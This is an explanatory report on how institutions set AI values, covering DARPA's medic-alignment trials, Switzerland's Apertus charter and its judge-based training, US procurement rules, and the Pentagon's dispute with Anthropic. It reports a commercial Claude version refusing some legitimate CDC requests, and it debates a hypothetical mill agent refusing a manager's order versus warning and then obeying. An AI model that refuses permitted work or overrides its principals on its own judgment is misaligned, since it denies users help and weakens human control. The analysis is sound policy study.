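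Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula, rather than the model, picks the option closest to the target. A target is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and changing it takes little computation. In one test outside triage, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used six attributes with seven levels each, and the same ratings could be used for all 117,649 possible targets.

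The thief scenario, with some invented details, illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the person who tried to stop the thief is a soldier in the medic's own unit, and the thief is a stranger. The model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 for both merit focus and affiliation focus, and "treat the soldier first" at 0.9 for both. The formula measures the straight-line distance between each option's ratings and the medic's profile.

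| Medic the AI copies | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance to "thief first" | Distance to "soldier first" | Treated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.06 | Thief |
| Medic B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.60 | Soldier |

Medic B cares little about who was to blame but strongly favours comrades, so an AI that copies her treats the comrade before the worse-injured stranger. The AI doesn't consider how severe the injuries are, because neither attribute measures severity.

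### The alignment score

The programme also needs to measure how closely an AI system matches a person. In a simple version from Kitware (2025), the score is 1 minus the gap between the system's average on an attribute and the target. If a medic's affiliation focus is 0.9 and the system's choices average 0.7, the score is 0.8. Kitware's tuned system scored 31% better on average than an untuned baseline.

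Averages can hide large differences. If a medic's choices always rate 0.5 for merit focus, while half the AI's choices rate 0 and half rate 1, both average 0.5. The score is then a perfect 1, although the two never decide alike. Cohn and colleagues found another problem with single-number targets. In a small internal test, scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even for systems they had designed to match the target perfectly.

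They therefore compare the whole spread of a person's choices with the whole spread of the system's, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

P(x) is how often the person makes a choice of type x, Q(x) is how often the system does, and M(x) is the average of the two. A lower divergence means better alignment. The divergence is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they never overlap, as in the merit example. If a medic favours the larger group of patients 75% of the time and the AI does so 25% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19.

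This measure needs more data than medics have time to provide. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. Their first full experiment used about 12 questions per attribute, and the next used six, with a statistical technique to turn the few answers into a smooth curve. A low score could therefore mean that the AI differs from the medic or that the researchers measured the medic inaccurately.

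### Whether medics trust an AI that decides as they would

*HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) restates DARPA's hypothesis that people should be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that can match them. To test this, the researchers measure participants' attributes, show them decisions from unnamed decision-makers, and ask how much they trust each decision-maker.

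The early results were weak. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then ran another experiment with clearer scenarios and found a link for one attribute, the priority on saving the most lives, but not for the other, the priority on patients' later quality of life. When they scored the same data with a new method, they found a link for both. The new method may well be better, but trying a second method after disappointing results gives researchers another chance to find what they hoped for, so the finding needed to be tested with new participants.

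McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. For each participant, they chose the most and least similar of the available AI profiles. The participant then rated decisions from the aligned system, the misaligned one and an untuned baseline. Alignment correlated with trust at r = .22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and r = .23 when they matched on several. Chance alone would rarely produce correlations this strong.

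A correlation of .23 is small. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in alignment account for about 5% of the differences in these medics' trust in a decision-maker. If alignment and trust both follow bell curves and two ratings are picked at random, the better-aligned decision-maker will also be the more trusted one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference.

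When participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This looks much more impressive than the correlation, but both results can be true. A forced choice shows which system someone prefers but not by how much, so a slight preference shared by nearly everyone would produce a high percentage. The correlation also reflects differences unrelated to alignment, such as some people giving everyone high ratings.

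That 85% matches DARPA's goal for the second phase of the programme, up from 60%, according to Kitware. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI to 85%. That would be a much bigger change, because a medic who prefers one system to another when she has to pick may still want to make the decision herself.

People without medical training respond in a similar way. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians recruited online, and counted a decision-maker as aligned if it made the same choice as the participant in a similar scenario. Agreement nearly doubled the odds of a higher trust rating, and the correlations between agreement and trust were .15 and .22 in the two groups of recruits. The participants had no expertise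 for an AI to match, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from people simply trusting those who agree with them.

### The British trials and the second phase

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using DARPA's methods at an army barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, researchers measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed decisions by an aligned or misaligned "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. The attributes included affiliation focus and merit focus, which Dstl illustrated with a choice between an injured attacker and a victim. The article gives no results.

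McVay and colleagues also used virtual reality to check whether the questionnaires predict what people do in more realistic conditions. They report that a person's measured attributes predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. A profile would be of little use on a battlefield if it predicted only answers to other questionnaires.

The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where a system has to balance keeping data secret and accurate with keeping services running. This phase also aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person approves individual decisions. DARPA had already said in 2023 that it expected both fully automated and semi-automated uses, with people able to override the algorithm.

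### Faithful alignment and partiality

An AI that copies a medic will be as altruistic as that medic. If she would risk her life for a stranger, the system will recommend that risk, although someone else may have to take it. It will also favour her own unit if she does. Korinek and Balwit would call the system directly aligned because it serves the person who uses it. The patients bear the consequences, but nobody consults them at any stage.

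A change in wording makes the problem easier to miss. In 2024, Hu and colleagues listed favouring one's own group as an example of a lack of fairness. The later list describes the same tendency neutrally, as a high score for affiliation focus, alongside a preference for searching or staying. Neutral terms are useful for measuring people, because medics may answer less honestly if a question accuses them of unfairness, but they are less suitable for deciding what an AI should do. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who treated a lightly injured comrade before a badly injured enemy would break that rule, and so would an AI that copied the medic's decision.

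Automation could also spread one person's partiality. A medic who favours her unit in an ordinary field hospital treats a limited number of patients and works beside colleagues with other priorities. Dstl hopes AI will use an experienced medic's principles to guide other practitioners and help treat larger groups faster. If those principles are Medic B's, strangers will wait longer wherever the system is used.

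Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the alignment score as a method for establishing "appropriate trust", but the score measures how closely a system's decisions resemble a person's. A medic who unfairly favours comrades will probably trust a system that does the same, and her trust won't be evidence that it is fair. Trust is unreliable even where a right answer exists. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found 49 cases in which physicians relied most on an AI system that had given a wrong answer, an over-reliance rate of 23.9%.

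The programme's search for trust may also influence which values it measures. In 2025 DARPA acknowledged that it still needed to understand "what to align to", and asked small companies to find attributes that predict trust. The programme could therefore leave out a moral quality, such as care for patients who cannot speak for themselves, if it made no difference to medics' trust.

A medic deciding whether to rely on an AI should consider more than whether it shares their values, even if those values are excellent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that sensible delegation also depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are and what actions it can take. An AI that shared a medic's priority on saving the most lives but misjudged which patients could survive would still treat the wrong people first.

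### The case for copying individuals

The best defence of the programme is that some questions have several acceptable answers. Two conscientious medics may disagree about whether to keep treating the patients in front of them or look for others who may be dying out of sight, and nobody has shown that one of them is wrong. If a ministry wrote a single answer into every system, it would replace a range of reasonable judgements with one that might be worse. An untuned model would not avoid the problem, because it has tendencies that nobody chose. Copying the medic at least leaves the judgement with someone who has training, knows the situation and can answer for it.

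This argument works well for search or stay. It also works for affiliation focus in the case Dstl describes, where the patients' injuries are comparable and something has to break the tie. It doesn't work when the favoured patient is less badly hurt, as in the thief scenario. Experts will disagree there too, but their disagreement doesn't make every answer acceptable. The comparison with radiologists has the same limit. Radiologists are all looking at the same organ, so an outline within their range is probably close to its real edge, whereas the range of medics' loyalties only shows how loyal medics are, not how loyal they should be.

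A public buyer could keep the method but limit the settings. It might let each medic choose any position on search or stay, but allow affiliation to matter only between patients with equally urgent injuries. The programme's tools could check whether a system stayed within those limits, since they already compare its choices with a target. A funder who wanted an altruistic system could also use them, for example to check for a low affiliation focus and a strong tendency to look for people nobody has mentioned. But Hu and colleagues were able to make a model more or less fair by changing its instructions, so the funder would have to control who could change the target after delivery.

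### What AICRAFT pays for

DARPA also funds AICRAFT, a small project whose stated purpose is to support AI alignment research. It has no stated connection with In the Moment and does not set out to make AI altruistic. Under AICRAFT, the technology company AE Studio planned to choose six researchers in spring 2026 and give each a funded engineering team for two weeks to test a risky idea about aligning, controlling or understanding AI systems. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the work and receive $1,000, and the most promising project could continue for three months.

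AE Studio judges the proposals itself. Mike Vaiana, who works there and helped run the self-other overlap experiments, said the company especially wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested. A researcher could therefore propose a test of whether a model identifies people its instructions leave out, if two weeks of engineering could give a first indication. The call did not ask for such tests, and two weeks would be too short for the mill trial, which includes several hundred ordinary jobs.

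Some people who care about AI safety object to any military involvement, because better control over AI could make weapons more effective. Vaiana replied that AICRAFT falls into the Pentagon's category for basic research, like grants from the National Science Foundation, not its categories for applications. That answers the charge that AICRAFT itself builds weapons, but an army might later use a method that makes AI follow its operator more reliably, whether to treat patients or to fire missiles.

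In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation presented a broader research agenda in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), arguing that companies neglect important problems with no immediate commercial use. The same market failure could justify public money for altruistic AI, but AI Forge is meant to solve neglected problems in national security.

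## Switzerland's public language model and its charter of values

Swiss public institutions wrote a charter of values for Apertus, a general-purpose language model, and trained the model to follow it, whereas DARPA's contractors copy the priorities of individual medics. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose computers they used to train it. The name is Latin for "open", and anyone can download, study and change the model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists five things the project publishes: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data, code, training recipes and values.

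One reason for building Apertus was to control its values. Schlag (2026), who co-leads the project, argues in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that whoever trains a model decides its values and what it refuses to do, so a country that relies on foreign models leaves those decisions to foreigners. Schlag also objects that a few people privately decide how most models behave. Apertus's charter was also written by a few people, but they published it.

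### What the charter requires

The Swiss AI Charter is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, trace it to Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Five articles describe a well-behaved chatbot that gives accurate answers, reasons soundly, is courteous, doesn't pose as a doctor or lawyer, and admits to being an AI. The other six have more to do with altruism.

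Article 9, on long-term effects, goes furthest. It says the model should consider later generations and reject solutions that "merely displace problems to other times, places, or populations". Switching off the textile mill's filter would move the mill's problem to the town downstream. The clause would also count against a town's vote to send its waste to the next town.

Article 4 requires the model to actively protect people against immediate threats to their wellbeing. Most of its clauses cover threats that come up in conversation, where the model should refuse a dangerous request, correct a dangerous falsehood, or direct someone in distress to professional help. The charter contains no instruction to look for people the model could help, as Forethought's good citizen would occasionally do.

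Under Article 8, the model should avoid paternalistic interventions and keep a clear line between assistance and overreach. Article 10 leaves ultimate control with humans, confines the model to "intended human purposes" and rules out "separate interests", including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Article 10 therefore excludes Hinton's AI mother, because her concern for the baby is her own. It probably doesn't exclude a habit of warning people, because a manager who has been warned still makes the decision.

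But Article 10 doesn't specify whose purposes count. The manager wants to save €2 million, while the Swiss public, which paid for the model, might want it to help keep rivers clean. An agent that put Article 10 first, and took "human purposes" to mean the manager's, would warn her and then obey, while one that put Article 9 first would refuse. Either agent might also suggest that the mill compensate the town, since under Article 5 the model should choose the least invasive option that achieves the essential objective.

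The charter is concerned almost entirely with humans. It does not mention animals, so animals such as trout matter only as part of the ecological systems that the model should consider under Article 9.

### From the charter to a score

A charter has no effect on a model until somebody turns it into training material. Apertus first learned to follow instructions by imitating sample answers, and only 226 of about 4.2 million samples dealt with the charter. Most of the charter's influence had to come from preference training.

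The researchers first sorted a public collection of chatbot prompts. They had Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, grade how much a good answer to each would depend on the respondent's ideology. "What is the capital of France?" should get the lowest grade, and a question about the most ethical way to reduce income inequality should get the highest. After adding some prompts chosen as contentious, they had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. They scored answers to the ordinary prompts with a ready-made reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. They used the charter to score only the answers to the controversial prompts, about 16% of the total.

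The researchers checked the sorting against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and Qwen's sorting matched the labels 73% of the time. Part of the mismatch arises because the categories have no sharp boundary, and the volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52% of the prompts.

If a prompt is sorted into the wrong group, its answers may not be scored against the charter. "Switch off the waste-water filter to cut costs" looks like a technical request because the manager doesn't mention the town. If Qwen had classified a prompt like that as ordinary, the answers would not have been scored against Article 9. The grading instructions list environmental and economic trade-offs as a sign of ideological sensitivity, but Qwen had to detect them.

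Five models from Meta and Alibaba then answered the controversial prompts, with instructions to respond either as a particular kind of person or as an assistant that followed the charter. Apertus also wrote ten answers to each prompt. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, now the judge, the full charter, a question and one answer, and told it "Don't think or explain." It rated the answer from 1 to 9.

They averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using only the rating it chose. These probabilities were available because a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. For example, if the judge gives a 30% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 20% to 8, the score is 6.9. They then had the judge compare the five best answers to each prompt in pairs, because in tests it had been slightly more accurate when comparing two answers than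 when rating them singly.

### From scores to behaviour

A score of 6.9 might be excellent for a question about a war and poor for one about school uniforms. The training method, called quantile reward policy optimization, therefore uses an answer's rank among the ten answers Apertus gave to the same prompt:

R = (number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher) / 10

If seven of the ten score 6.9 or less, R is 0.7. Training then tries to change the probability that Apertus will give the answer:

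new probability = old probability × e^(R/b) / [b × (e^(1/b) − 1)]

Here b controls how closely training keeps the model to its old behaviour. For Apertus it averaged about 0.03, a loose constraint. At that setting, an answer at least as good as all ten should become about 33 times as likely, one at least as good as nine of them only 1.2 times as likely, and the answer with an R of 0.7 about 660 times less likely. These are targets, and training in small steps probably moves the model only part of the way to them.

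The arithmetic gives the judge a lot of power, because the largest gains go to whichever good answer it ranks first. The judge therefore has to choose well among good answers, as well as tell them from bad ones. Suppose two answers to the mill's manager are both polite, accurate and well argued, but one refuses to switch off the filter and the other warns her and obeys. If the judge slightly preferred one of them, training would push the model strongly towards it.

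### Who interprets the charter

Qwen3-32B sorted the prompts, wrote some of the answers and judged them. To test the judge, Hernández-Cano and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in stages, for example by adding false facts, contradictions or spelling mistakes, and then checked whether the scores fell. This was a reasonable test of whether the judge could detect poor work, but it did not show whether the judge would weigh a town's water against a manager's authority as Swiss residents would.

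Although the charter is Swiss, the training relied on Qwen's interpretation of it. That interpretation matters a good deal for a phrase such as "intended human purposes", though little for "admit that you are an AI". The same would be true if the judge were an American or Swiss model. The project's openness offers some protection, because outsiders who distrust Qwen can score the answers with another model and see where the scores differ.

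In May 2026 Schlag described a broader arrangement in which various open models judge answers against the charter. A panel should depend less on one model's quirks, though models trained on similar text may share many of them. Schlag also noted that Apertus learns its behaviour without direct human feedback. Some human judgement enters indirectly, since people helped produce the 26 million comparisons used to train the reward model for ordinary prompts.

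The judge scores answers without giving reasons, so Apertus can learn reasons only from the answers that score well. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour generalised further when the training material included ethical reasoning. The charter may help, because Article 5 requires the model to explain which values it has balanced and why.

The developers changed the procedure for Apertus 1.5, which they released on 24 July 2026. According to Xu and colleagues, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went through a separate stage of training on the charter. The larger and more capable model, with 70 billion, did not, though the charter is meant to guide the alignment of both. Public AI, the group that offers Apertus to users abroad, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version follows the charter more closely.

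### A survey on the charter

Before training the model on the charter, the researchers surveyed 163 people in Switzerland to find out whether residents accepted it. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88% passed a basic attention check. Each person read the articles one at a time, in random order, and said how far an AI chatbot should follow each one.

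Average agreement with the charter's articles was 97.3% excluding people who were neutral or unsure, and about 91% including them. With those people excluded, Article 6, on the limits of professional advice, had the lowest agreement, at 92.6%. For Article 4, on preventing harm, 91.3% chose the strongest answer, "always/definitely yes". Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

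That conclusion is too strong. The sample was small, and people who join research panels don't represent the whole country. The survey covered only Swiss residents, so it can't show that the values are particularly Swiss; Norwegians might also like accurate answers and dislike harm. Each article also contains several clauses, so someone who approved of Article 9 may have been thinking of future generations and hardly noticed the clause about displaced problems.

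The larger problem is that hardly anyone opposes such principles until they conflict. In an invented example, 100 people in each of two towns take the survey, and all agree with Articles 9 and 10. The researchers then ask what an agent should do about the mill's filter if the manager will not compensate anyone.

| | Agree with Article 9 | Agree with Article 10 | Agent should refuse | Agent should warn, then obey |
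|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern town | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Southern town | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The survey gives the same perfect result in both towns, but an agent that satisfied 90% of people in one would satisfy 10% in the other. A developer who saw only the first two columns could not tell which agent to build.

The real survey did ask respondents to rank the 11 articles by importance. On average, Article 2, on knowledge and reasoning, ranked well ahead of the rest. Human agency and preventing harm also ranked high, while long-term effects ranked near the bottom. A general ranking is a poor guide to a particular case, though. The low rank of long-term effects might suggest that the agent should obey the manager, but someone who usually puts human control first might still want the agent to refuse when an entire town would be harmed.

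Article 5 also ranked low, although it covers what the model should do when the other articles conflict. Perhaps people found it dry compared with "preventing harm". Asking them to choose between two competing answers to real dilemmas, as the judge had to do many thousands of times, would have been more informative. Someone would still have had to combine their choices, and no method of combining conflicting preferences is perfect.

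### The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, two months after the release, EPFL's AI centre and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they chose its members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of those, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted to match the population by age, sex, education and political views.

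The questionnaire asked whom people trusted to develop and use AI responsibly:

| Organisation | High or very high trust |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% |
| Swiss public authorities | 42% |
| EU regulators | 27% |
| Technology companies | 10% |
| Social media companies | under 2% |

These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants universities to build a public model. They warrant some caution, because only about one person in ten replied, and people who distrust universities may be less likely to answer a university's survey about technology.

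People can trust universities to build AI without wanting them to choose its values. In the questionnaire, 31% of respondents said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, and 27% didn't know. ETH Zurich and EPFL are public institutions, but voters did not choose the people who wrote the charter, and no minister signed it.

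The assembly met over two weekends. It spent the first day learning about AI, then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term public funding for research, and labels for work made by humans. It considered AI in Swiss life as a whole, and the charter was not among the five issues it chose.

One of its mottos, "AI, good servant, bad master", is still relevant to the charter. The participants opposed AI that makes decisions in people's place and wanted limits on how far it can act by itself. Their position is close to Article 10, and an agent that warns the manager fits it better than one that refuses her order. But the motto leaves open whether the mill's agent should serve the manager or the valley. The participants also wrote that AI must serve "human beings", which could include the people who drink from the river.

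An assembly of forty people cannot represent all of Switzerland, and this one did not include the German- and Italian-speaking regions. But its members had four days to learn, argue and change their minds, which the 163 survey respondents did not. The two exercises would have worked better together, with an assembly to discuss the charter's hard cases and a larger survey to check whether other residents agreed.

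### Who uses Apertus

By September 2026, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and then abandon it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

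The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and would rather not send them to a foreign company. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses the model to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on Apertus, and AI Singapore used it for a version of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes a prototype chatbot built on Apertus by Current AI, an organisation that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI.

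Most of these users wanted privacy, language support or openness, and none is reported to have chosen the model because of its charter. A model translating a residence permit also rarely has to choose between its user's interests and a stranger's. Altruism would matter most where an agent acts in the world, as at the mill.

Apertus is least ready for those uses. Artificialy, a company in Ticino that works extensively with the model and praises its translations, told Swissinfo that Apertus still trails other open-weight models at tasks that need several independent steps. (Open-weight developers release the model itself but not necessarily the data and code behind it.) Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the original and more likely to indicate when it lacked an answer, but still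 worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources. The agency had not used Apertus for any client.

An engineer at Artificialy estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5 does better on nearly every test. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller model follows instructions better than any model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. The larger model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

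Some of the gap results from the project's own principles. The developers use only openly available data, leave out websites whose owners object to AI training, and reject material with restrictive licences. In one experiment, removing such material from the sample answers cut average test scores by about 6%. This is a kind of altruism, since the developers accept a weaker model for the sake of writers and publishers, most of whom will never use it. The weaker model also has fewer users, so the charter reaches fewer people.

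Schlag told CSCS that Apertus is meant to be a trustworthy foundation for others to build on, not to compete with the leading companies' models. But those who build on it need not keep its values, because they can retrain it or leave out the recommended standing instructions, which contain a summary of the charter.

More computing power would narrow the gap, but Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people dispute how the country divides it. In May 2026, Schlag expected a second generation later that year, with models up to ten times as large. By September, the project had moved it to 2027 in its official plan.

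### The promised revision

According to its preamble, the charter will change through "participatory refinement". In 2025 Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus, planned to open the charter to a democratic process involving other institutions and communities, but they gave no date.

There is little sign that this has happened. In May 2026 Schlag still presented the charter as "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave. The charter was renamed the Apertus Charter in July, but Public AI did not mention any consultation when it announced the change. In November the latest items on the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, were about a summit for developers of open models, new ways to run the software, and version 1.5.

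Publishing the charter lets anyone criticise it but doesn't oblige the developers to change it. A revision involving residents would not be hard to organise, because EPFL has already run a citizens' assembly on AI, and the published answers and scores contain thousands of cases on which residents could check the judge's choices. The timing matters more, because a new charter has no effect on models that have finished training. To influence the values of the second generation, residents would need to have their say before the developers start preference training.

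## Values set by governments in the United States and China

Swiss institutions built their own model, but a government can also influence the values of models it doesn't build. It can refuse to buy models that lack certain properties, or forbid companies to offer them to the public. The United States has mostly done the first, and China the second. Neither is trying to make AI altruistic, but officials in both countries have had to turn disputed terms into requirements they can check, and a government that wanted to buy altruistic AI would have to do the same.

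### Two principles for federal buyers

The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), numbered 14319, requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

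The neutrality principle has a wide exception, which allows developers to build in partisan or ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Under the order, vendors can be open about such judgements by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. A company that published a charter requiring its model to warn about polluted rivers might therefore comply, even if an official thought concern for rivers was ideological.

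The order names only one dogma, DEI, which the president's opponents tend to hold. Officials below the president have been more even-handed. The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), omits "such as DEI" when it restates the principle. The Department of Energy's contract clause prohibits a system from favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default.

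### What vendors disclose and what contracts require

Under M-26-04, an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, it can also ask about standing instructions, content filters, tests for political bias, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It should not demand the model's weights where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum does not prohibit any particular model.

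Contracts must make eligibility and payment conditional on meeting the relevant requirements, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays to remove the system. The memorandum exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own office. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

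Under the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers, the contractor tests its system with "prompt pairs", such as requests to argue for and against a carbon tax. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't fix it in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination.

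The department also requires an AI impact assessment before it invites bids, much as Korinek and Balwit proposed for government-funded AI. Officials must consider civil rights, privacy, security, bias and human oversight. The list does not specifically mention costs to outsiders, so officials could complete an assessment of the mill's agent without recording the town's €1 million.

### How far agencies have enforced the principles

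The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, signed its own AI directive on the day of the deadline (GSA, 2026). The Department of Energy's letter followed in May and left out the contracts under which companies manage and operate its sites. The Pentagon issued contract templates only on 20 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a notice that an AI's answer may break the principles (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). No agency appears to have ended a contract over either principle.

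GSA moved away from the language of neutrality. Its March draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments" and, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), barred contractors from refusing to answer because of their own discretionary policies. The second rule would have been a serious problem for the harm-avoiding agent at the mill, which refuses because of its developer's policy. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of a revised draft in June (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

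Under the version in force since 19 October, vendors mostly have to make "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that this version also sets a cap of 25% of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order, on what a vendor pays to remove a system after a termination for cause.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement was "both technically and contractually", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people will disagree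 about what counts as ideological.

Her objection matters for altruism because Forethought's prosocial drives are meant to make an agent act without being asked. An agent's unprompted warning about a town's water is unsolicited content, and an official hostile to environmental rules could call it ideological. The official might lose that argument, but a cautious vendor could avoid the dispute by training the agent not to give such warnings.

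### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with limits the company set on the government's use of its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), national security agencies used versions of Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

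Both restrictions protect people other than the user, but Anthropic's reasons were only partly altruistic. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude's own dispositions had caused a separate problem in 2025, when the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix that.

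On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and said its "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

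| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
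| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts' different conclusions about motive don't contradict each other, because the courts were applying different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, "not why". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. The courts' findings about free speech are harder to reconcile.

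On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Pentagon contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department unless the court overturns the September ruling.

The best argument for the Pentagon is accountability. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means well. OpenAI prefers obedience for a similar reason. An altruistic agent makes the problem worse because nobody elected the people who trained it.

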